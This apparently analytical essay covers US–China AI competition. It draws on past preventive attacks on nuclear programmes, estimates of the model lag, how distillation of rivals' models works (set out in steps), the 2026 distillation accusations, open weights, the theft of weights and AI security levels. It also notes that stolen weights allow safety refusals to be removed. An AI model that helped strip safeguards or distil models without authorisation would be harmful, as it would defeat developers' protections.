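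Egypt also tried to follow Israel. Analysts cited in NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* attribute much of the money and political support for Egypt's nuclear programme between 1960 and 1967 to Ben-Gurion's announcement. The BESA Center's *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia* (2018) recounts a 1995 interview in which Salah Hedayat, who ran Egypt's atomic energy agency, confirmed that Egypt had a military programme until Nasser's death in 1970. At the end of 1965 the government invited bids for a 150-megawatt power reactor, officially to desalinate seawater. It also reportedly asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons in 1965 and 1967 (Gregory 1995). None of this brought Egypt close to a bomb, while by 1966 Israel could probably have tested one within a year or so.

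Historians disagree about what part Israel's Dimona reactor played in the crisis that led to the Six-Day War of June 1967. Avner Cohen, introducing a collection of documents in the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* (2017), thinks it played a large part. Egyptian jets flew over the reactor on 17 and 26 May, and Israeli commanders feared that an air raid was imminent. Cohen considers it widely accepted that Egypt planned to attack Israeli air bases, and probably Dimona, on the morning of 27 May. Nasser called off the attack at the last moment after warnings from Washington and Moscow. Cohen leaves open whether Dimona was a high priority for Egypt or mainly an Israeli preoccupation.

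In *Missing the mark*, Elbahtimy (2018) found that the Dimona reactor played only a marginal role in Egyptian decisions during the 1967 crisis. He argues that Egypt ended up at war through miscalculation and had no deliberate plan to destroy the reactor. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue in *Foxbats over Dimona* that the Soviet leadership provoked the war to eliminate the reactor. *The Israeli Military and the Origins of the 1967 War* (2007), a review in Middle East Quarterly, contrasts this "sensational" thesis with the more traditional account of the Israeli historian Ami Gluska. The Egyptian sources that Elbahtimy uses in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* suggest that the war surprised Moscow, which is hard to reconcile with a Soviet plot. Egypt's military and political records remain closed, so nobody can settle the question.

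None of these accounts gives much support to the idea that a state attacks once it loses hope of catching up. According to Elbahtimy, Egypt left Dimona alone for more than six years despite its poor prospects. In Cohen's account, Egypt came within hours of attacking before threats from the superpowers stopped it. Israeli intelligence had not taken Nasser's pledge of preventive war very seriously, partly because much of his army was tied down in Yemen. The crisis also hastened what Nasser had wanted to prevent, as Israeli scientists assembled the country's first nuclear devices in the days before the war.

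### Who attacks nuclear programmes?

Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but there have been enough attacks on nuclear programmes for a statistical study. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers all known instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. As Fuhrmann and Kreps explain in Good Authority, they included wartime bombing, surprise attacks in peacetime, and plans that governments dropped. They tested which conditions made states more likely to attack or to seriously consider attacking.

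Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state is more likely to target another country's nuclear programme if the two have fought before, if the other country is highly authoritarian, and if their foreign policy interests conflict. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the same data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. An earlier version of the paper, from 2009, adds that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. But India, for example, held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation.

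In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars already under way. He also describes about ten rivalries in which one side considered an attack and then dropped the idea, as the United States did after planning to strike China's programme in the early 1960s. The table lists the clearest cases according to which side already had a bomb or was closer to having one.

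| Attacker and target | Date | Attacker's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies, Germany | 1942–44 | ahead, but feared being behind | attacked during a war |
| Egypt, Israel | 1967 | behind | planned, according to some historians |
| Israel, Iraq | 1981 | ahead | surprise attack |
| Libya, Israel | 1981 | behind | sought partners and found none |
| India, Pakistan | 1982–87 | ahead | considered and dropped |
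| Pakistan, India | 1984 | behind | considered and dropped |
| United States, Iraq | 1991 | ahead | attacked during a war |
| Iraq, Israel | 1991 | behind | fired missiles during a war and missed |
| United States, North Korea | 1994 | ahead | considered and dropped |
| Israel, Syria | 2007 | ahead | surprise attack |

Iran and Iraq also bombed each other's nuclear facilities during their war in the 1980s, when neither country's nuclear program was clearly ahead. In June 2025, Israel and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked Iran's nuclear facilities.

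States that were ahead carried out every surprise attack in the table. Lagging states considered attacking, but the only one that attacked was Iraq in 1991, when it was already at war. This is limited evidence that lagging states rarely resort to force, because Fuhrmann and Kreps set out to explain attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Their study therefore largely leaves out cases in which a state without the bomb faces one that has it. Lagging states are also often too weak to attack. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed South Africa's nuclear plants on its own. China today is far more capable than Zambia, Libya or Egypt were.

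*Unfair fights*, a study of emerging nuclear powers, also finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal in power. That fits the record of strong states bombing weak ones. The finding would be mildly reassuring about the United States and China, whose power is much more evenly matched.

During the Second World War, British commandos, American bombers and Norwegian saboteurs attacked a plant in Norway that produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The Allies feared that Germany might get the bomb first, and they attacked even though they were racing to build their own. Since they were already at war with Germany, the raids carried no risk of starting one. A state that can sabotage a rival's AI programme with little risk is in a similar position, and the earlier calculation suggests it might do so even if it had a good chance of catching up.

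No dataset records how much progress governments expected to make. Fuhrmann and Kreps can show that past wars matter, but not whether confidence in catching up would have changed a decision.

### Are complex weapons harder to copy now?

The Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb in four years, but a follower may not be able to copy today's weapons that quickly. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) disputes the common assumption that latecomers can close a gap cheaply by using the leader's discoveries. Weapons have become vastly more complex since the late nineteenth century, with more components that have to work together under harsher conditions. Much of the knowledge needed to build them now lies in the experience of engineers and firms, so a spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine still lacks what its makers learned from years of failed tests.

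Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. Germany put its first modern battleship into service in 1909, about three years after Britain's *Dreadnought*. China, despite extensive espionage, put its J-20 stealth fighter into service about twelve years after the American F-22, and they argue that it still fell short, especially in its engines.

Groves reasoned in a similar way in the 1940s, when he doubted that Soviet industry could support a bomb project, and he overestimated how long it would take by about 16 years. Still, the Soviet experience fits part of the argument, because producing the material for the bomb was a bigger obstacle than learning how it worked. Spies delivered the design before the crash programme began, and the delay came from the plutonium reactor.

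Most of these difficulties don't apply to a finished AI model, because a copy of its weights performs exactly as well as the original on suitable hardware. A state that steals the weights doesn't have to manufacture parts or work out how they fit together, so the theft is more like stealing a working aircraft than stealing its blueprints. The state can also run as many copies as its chips allow.

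Gilli and Gilli's argument applies much better to the chips and expertise needed to build a model than to the model itself. Advanced chips are among the most complex products made. Training a frontier model also depends on engineers who know from experience why large training runs fail, and a copied model file contains little of that knowledge. A follower could therefore reproduce each model soon after it appears and still be unable to build the next one. It would remain dependent on its rival, and would be confident of catching up only as long as it expected to keep getting copies.

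AI may favour the follower in one way that fighters such as the F-22 do not, because an AI model that is good at research can help design its successor. A state with a copy of such a model might use it to acquire the expertise that Gilli and Gilli consider so hard to steal, provided that it had enough compute to run the model.

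## How far behind are Chinese AI models, and how much do distillation and open weights help?

In early December 2026, the strongest downloadable Chinese model matched the test scores an American model had reached about three months earlier. Other estimates of the lag from the same year range from a few weeks to eight months, so a Chinese leader wondering whether China can catch up in time could find expert support for either confidence or worry. The leader would also need to know how much the short lag depends on copying American models.

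### Turning test scores into months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a developer publishes a model's weights to the first day a public model with private weights scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A follower's lag grows by a day every day and drops suddenly when the follower releases a better model.

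Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 144.6, on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on 16 April, seven and a half months earlier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

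A small error in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Epoch AI's margin of error puts DeepSeek-V3.2's score between about 141 and 147. American models passed the bottom of that range in December 2024 and the top by July 2025, so the true lag could have been anywhere from under six months to more than eleven.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the ability of AI models with a method from school examinations, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task.

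When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI estimates the lag in months by plotting scores against release dates and fitting one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. The lines were roughly eight months apart, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

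The gap was smaller on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, where CAISI calculated that the model matched American models only two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper gives a larger gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, although CAISI is part of the leading state's government and so is hardly neutral. It fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and developers could not have tuned their models to two of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on a set of graduate-level science questions. It fell much further behind on a private software test that CAISI built, scoring 44% against 78%.

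### Has the lag been shrinking?

Most of these measurements suggest that the gap has narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two best open models, both Chinese, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026.

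| Measured by | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1 at release | January 2025 | 130 days |
| AISI | open and closed models, cyber skills only | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | open and closed models, cyber skills only | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
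| Epoch AI | best open and best closed models | early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 when its weights came out | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The rows use different tests, so only rows from the same source show a trend. Progress was uneven. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model up to then, but only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model from August.

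Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it beat every American model except the two newest on Artificial Analysis's ranking. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up and that the gap was now a matter of weeks.

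Others thought the scores overstated the model's abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 for popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its wider abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was also sceptical. His *On Kimi K3* put the model at least four months behind and probably six.

The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3's hacking skills together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A government that fears domination should care more about this kind of test than about general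 rankings, because hacking is one way a lead in AI could become a military advantage.

The American lead looks smallest on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026), citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the gap there between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) calls the same gap near parity. But voters mostly ask questions that many models can answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of who leads on the hardest work.

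### Private models and faster progress

All these measurements compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the public lag is misleading only if one side withholds its models for longer. If American companies test a model privately for four months before release and Chinese companies do so for one, a public lag of three months means an actual lag of six.

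Raschka's method also makes Chinese companies look slightly slower than they are, because he dates their models from the day the weights come out. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3 eleven days before the planned release of its weights.

A follower that is three months behind may need more or less than three months to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's level, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. In early 2026 the best open models were four months behind by the backward-looking measure and 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September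 2024. At that pace, a follower would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now", meaning that each brings more progress than it used to. If the leader is improving twice as fast, a follower can halve its lag in months and still be as far behind in ability. The gap in ability determines how much danger a lagging state is in, and the forward-looking gap determines how long the danger lasts.

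### What Chinese developers have achieved themselves

The clearest case of a Chinese company reproducing an American advance is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, and published its weights. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply copy it and had to find a training method that worked. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that DeepSeek did this faster than many American companies.

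Later Chinese models have mostly matched an American level of performance without reproducing a particular invention:

| American advance | Chinese equivalent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| first reasoning model, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| level of GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| level of Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |

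Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones, so they have worked hard on efficiency. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) described several of their advances to a committee of the US Congress. Language models relate each piece of a text to the pieces before it, a step called attention, and the computation this requires grows steeply as texts get longer. DeepSeek developed a version of attention that skips most of these comparisons, and the Chinese company Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built a different version that handles texts of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) with far less computation. Chinese developers also rely heavily on designs in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but uses only 104 billion of them for each token.

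American researchers recognise this work as genuine innovation, according to Chan. It is less clear that such work could ever put China ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with little compute to keep up with richer ones. It can improve its own algorithms and data faster than they do, replicate their innovations, or train on the output of their models. Only the first could put it ahead, though the other two might bring it close enough to overtake them later. Each method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer ones. If DeepSeek finds a way to train models at half the cost and publishes it, an American company with ten times the compute can use the same method and keep its advantage. Chinese developers publish much of their research, so many of their discoveries also help their rivals.

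### How distillation works

Distillation is the third of these ways. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. A developer who wants to distil a rival's model does roughly the following:

1. It writes a large number of questions and tasks in the areas where it wants its own model to improve, such as programming or mathematics.
2. It sends them to the teacher through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, and stores the answers. Where it can, it also gets the teacher to write out its reasoning.
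3. It discards poor answers, for example by running the teacher's code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, so that the student becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

The original form of distillation needs more access than this, because the student trains on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. In a sentence about the bolts of a bridge, the teacher might give "corroded" 60%, "loose" 25% and "missing" 10% as the next word. A student trained on these probabilities learns how likely the teacher was to write each word, while one trained on the finished sentence learns only that the teacher wrote "corroded". Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the full probabilities, as MindStudio explains, so an outsider has to train on finished text.

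Distillation can pass on a teacher model's reasoning skills if the training text includes the teacher's reasoning. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released much smaller models trained on R1's written-out reasoning, and they did well on difficult mathematics problems. MindStudio, a software company, argues that training on finished text mostly passes on style and tone, and little of the teacher's deeper reasoning, but that goes too far for cases like this one. Distillation seems to work best for skills that the teacher can demonstrate in writing and the developer can check. It works less well for broad knowledge, which a model acquires from vast amounts of text, and for anything the developer did not think to ask about.

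The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor hacking scores. One possible reason is that American models refuse many requests to write attack code, which would leave a model trained on their outputs with few examples to learn from. But Moonshot might also have put little effort into these skills.

Claims that distillation is extremely cheap usually leave out the cost of building the student, the model that is trained on another model's answers. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable assistant for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. He describes Llama as the teacher, but it was the student, and the answers came from an OpenAI model. The $600 covered only the final step, after Meta had paid to train Llama. A Chinese company that distils Claude or GPT likewise has to build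 a strong model of its own first, which takes most of the compute.

A student model also cannot start learning from a teacher model until the teacher is available. Training on the teacher's answers moves the student towards the teacher's level but gives it no examples of anything better. A developer can partly get around this by combining the best answers of several teachers, or by training the student on problems with checkable solutions until it outperforms its teacher at them. The second method is not distillation, though, and the leading companies use it too, with more compute. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026), the Chinese columnist She Zongming similarly calls distillation a shortcut for followers but no route to the lead.

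### The accusations of 2026

Developers commonly distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented similar campaigns, according to Chan.

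That spring, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the complaint in a memo on what he called adversarial distillation. As Elbaum recounts, Kratsios warned that the services through which companies sell access to their models had become an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property, allowing rivals to build nearly equivalent models while spending much less on research.

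Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the most detailed accusations in a joint advisory in September. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had already named. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around American companies' ban on Chinese users, the six allegedly bought access through a grey market of intermediaries known as transfer stations, which disguise where a request comes from. If one route was blocked, their software switched to another. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

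China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy. According to She, the company attributed the model's improvement to its own design changes, including a new attention method and a new training algorithm.

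Neither the ministry's reply nor Moonshot's rules out that the companies bought and used outputs from American models on a large scale. The ministry mainly defended the practice as normal. Moonshot could have made real innovations and also trained on answers from Claude.

### How much of the catching up does distillation explain?

Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. Elbaum says measuring this would be complex, but considers it highly likely that distillation accounts for a significant portion. He reasons that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 15%, so Chinese companies lack the compute for the trial and error needed to discover everything themselves. This shows that they need some substitute for compute, but they could also use efficient designs or rent foreign data centres. Chan mentions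 both, along with smuggled chips, and told Congress that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

The security agencies alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thought that distillation had contributed to a relatively small degree at most. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). His judgement is more credible because he works for a company that also complains of distillation. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the agencies' claims (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

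The dates support the sceptics, at least about Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it around 9 June 2026, five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3. A model of K3's size takes months to train, so data from Claude Fable 5 could have shaped only the final stage of training.

The agencies' dates for DeepSeek's distillation are also inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had come out in January. DeepSeek continued to update V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. But their description cannot be right as written, which makes it harder to rely on their stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development.

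The amount of text involved is also small. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, a fraction of one percent of the trillions used to train a large model. But the distilled text is much more valuable than average training text, because developers use it at the end of training, when a model that already has general knowledge learns to reason, write code and carry out tasks. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz called Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in the final stage of training than in the long first stage.

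Distillation therefore probably shortens the lag by some months, especially in skills such as programming, while the strength of the underlying models comes mostly from Chinese companies' own work and compute. She offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as further evidence, since Moonshot released it in October, after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. The timing is suggestive, but Moonshot could have trained the model partly on answers collected earlier, or found ways around the defences. A better test will be whether the lag grows over the next year as those defences improve.

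A Chinese leader has better information than outsiders about how much his country's companies depend on American models. If the companies could manage without those models, he should stay confident of catching up whatever Washington does, short of cutting off the companies' compute or something almost as severe. Otherwise, his confidence lasts only as long as American companies sell their best models to the public.

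### What open weights give to followers

Publishing a model's weights gives followers much more than selling access does, and the developer can't take the weights back. Followers can run the model, build on it, study how it works, and see the full probabilities for every token. That lets them use the original form of distillation, with no limit on the number of questions.

In 2024 the leading open models were American. Raschka calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best private models when it came out. Developers everywhere, including in China, could build on it. Alibaba's Qwen models have since overtaken Llama in popularity, and the strongest open models now come from China. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and was about six months behind the frontier, twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

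China can therefore no longer catch up by downloading American models, because the best ones available for download are weaker than its own. Europe offers even less. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored below DeepSeek's R1 from that January. American and European releases are still useful in smaller ways. Chinese engineers can take ideas from their design, use a model that is better than their own at a particular task, or distill the models without breaking into anything. The American agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI had already published.

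States behind China gain far more from open weights. Russia, Iran or any other country can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and have a model about three months behind the American frontier without paying for any of the research. A government could run it without much difficulty. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes four bits, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Chan reports that developers from Japan to Africa are building on Chinese models, and that these models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

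A country with only a few servers can run some copies of the model, but not the huge numbers that a leading state could use for research or cyberattacks. It also still depends on new weights, and can't control whether it keeps getting them.

Chinese companies publish weights because it serves their own interests. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Chan explains that a company like Moonshot lacks the hardware to serve every user itself, but can still spread its influence by publishing a strong model. It can also earn money by selling access and subscriptions. Moonshot might stop publishing if it had enough chips to serve the whole market, or if Beijing decided that the models had become too useful to potential enemies. If Chinese companies did stop, Russia would lose its easiest way of keeping up, even if China was still only three months behind the United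 States.

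## What could a lagging state gain by stealing a rival's model?

By theft, a lagging state could get models that a company keeps to itself, whereas distillation and open weights give access only to models that the company sells or publishes. A state that copied the weights of an unreleased American model would have the same model as its rival without paying to train it. How much this would help depends largely on whether the state could repeat the theft and how many chips it had.

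### A finished model, or the means to build the next one

Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who had the weights could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens of text for the price of training GPT-4.

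A stolen model also comes with abilities that a distilled one may lack. Distillation teaches a model little about tasks that the original refuses, such as writing attack code. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) points out that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety training behind such refusals. The thief can then use all of the original model's abilities.

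A lagging state could also steal research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls these algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train that model further. A state that stole this method before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained from then on more useful, although the theft would not have given it a model.

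Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls to about a third in a year, so methods a year ahead of its own would help a lagging state train models about as much as tripling its compute.

A lagging state would need enough compute, data and skilled engineers to use stolen methods. A state without these resources could still sell the methods or pass them to a better-equipped partner. Russia, for example, might gain more by trading American research secrets to China than by using them itself.

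Stolen weights close the gap at once, but it reopens when the leader trains its next model. Stolen methods narrow the gap more slowly but can keep helping for several generations of models. A model's weights also reveal some of the methods its developers used.

### How well do AI companies protect their models?

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security, according to which attackers a system could probably stop.

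| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, of a kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year |
| 5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

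Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants American companies to be able to reach level 5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. A few might have had some level 4 protections, and some companies were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, puts the leading companies broadly at level 3. If both estimates are right, security improved over the year but still fell short of what would stop a capable government. Anthropic said that the security standard it adopted for its more advanced models did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

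Methods are harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. Methods are spread across code, documents and the memories of many employees. Thiergart says that a valuable research secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even a transformative idea could leak in a conversation at a party.

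The publicly known incidents are less serious than a government stealing a frontier model. RAND knows of one or perhaps two leading models that leaked beyond recovery, and cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Thiergart mentions a Chinese engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Such access is worth far less than the model's weights, because the company can revoke it.

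The lack of a known theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

China's record also gives American companies little reason to expect restraint. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, told Wiblin in September 2025 that the thefts are generally thought to have resumed within a few months.

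### Can a large lead survive theft?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a very large lead is unlikely as long as capable states can steal model weights. They wrote in 2025 that AI companies' security was at levels 2 to 3, and that no quick fix would raise it to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A competitor could therefore keep catching up by stealing the newest model, if it had the skill to run and improve it. That skill may become easier to acquire, because capable AI systems can supply some of the expertise.

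*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions a similar view, that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. It attributes this view to an interview that Toner gave to Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* in August 2026, and to an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote both papers, Toner is the only independent source cited for the view.

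Companies cannot rule out theft, but that does not mean a lagging state can rely on it. Spies may fail, steal an older model, or lose their access just before the leader makes its most important advance. RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely mount their most elaborate operations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might help companies secure their systems, but it could also help attackers, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more.

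The possibility of stealing a rival's model could change a decision to attack, even if the theft might fail. Suppose a lagging state's own research gives it only a 10% chance of catching up in time. In the earlier example, an open strike was worthwhile if the chance of catching up was below 25%, so this state would attack. Now suppose it also has a 50% chance of stealing the decisive model, and that having the model would be enough to catch up. Its overall chance of catching up rises to 55% (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), so an open strike is no longer worthwhile. Covert sabotage still is, because in that example it was worthwhile for any chance below 80%.

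Thiergart warns that stolen research secrets could also help an attacker plan more effective sabotage. A company that finds a foreign intelligence service in its network may not be able to tell whether the intruders came to copy the model or to damage it. The leading state might then treat an attempt to catch up as the beginning of an attack.

### The same model with a tenth of the compute

The calculation assumed that a state catches up once it has the leader's model. Delaney doubts this, because China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same models.

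Suppose a leading state with a million chips and a lagging state with 100,000 have identical model weights. Each copy of the model needs ten chips. Both states use half their chips to run copies that work as researchers and the other half for experiments, each of which occupies 1,000 chips for a week.

| | Leading state | Lagging state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies running at once | 50,000 | 5,000 |
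| Experiments running at once | 500 | 50 |
| Experiments in a year | 26,000 | 2,600 |

Each copy of the model is equally capable in both states. The lagging state can do a job of fixed size just as well, but with fewer copies it takes longer. If finding and fixing the weaknesses in a country's military networks took a million hours of the model's work, the leading state's 50,000 copies would finish in 20 hours and the lagging state's 5,000 copies in a little over eight days.

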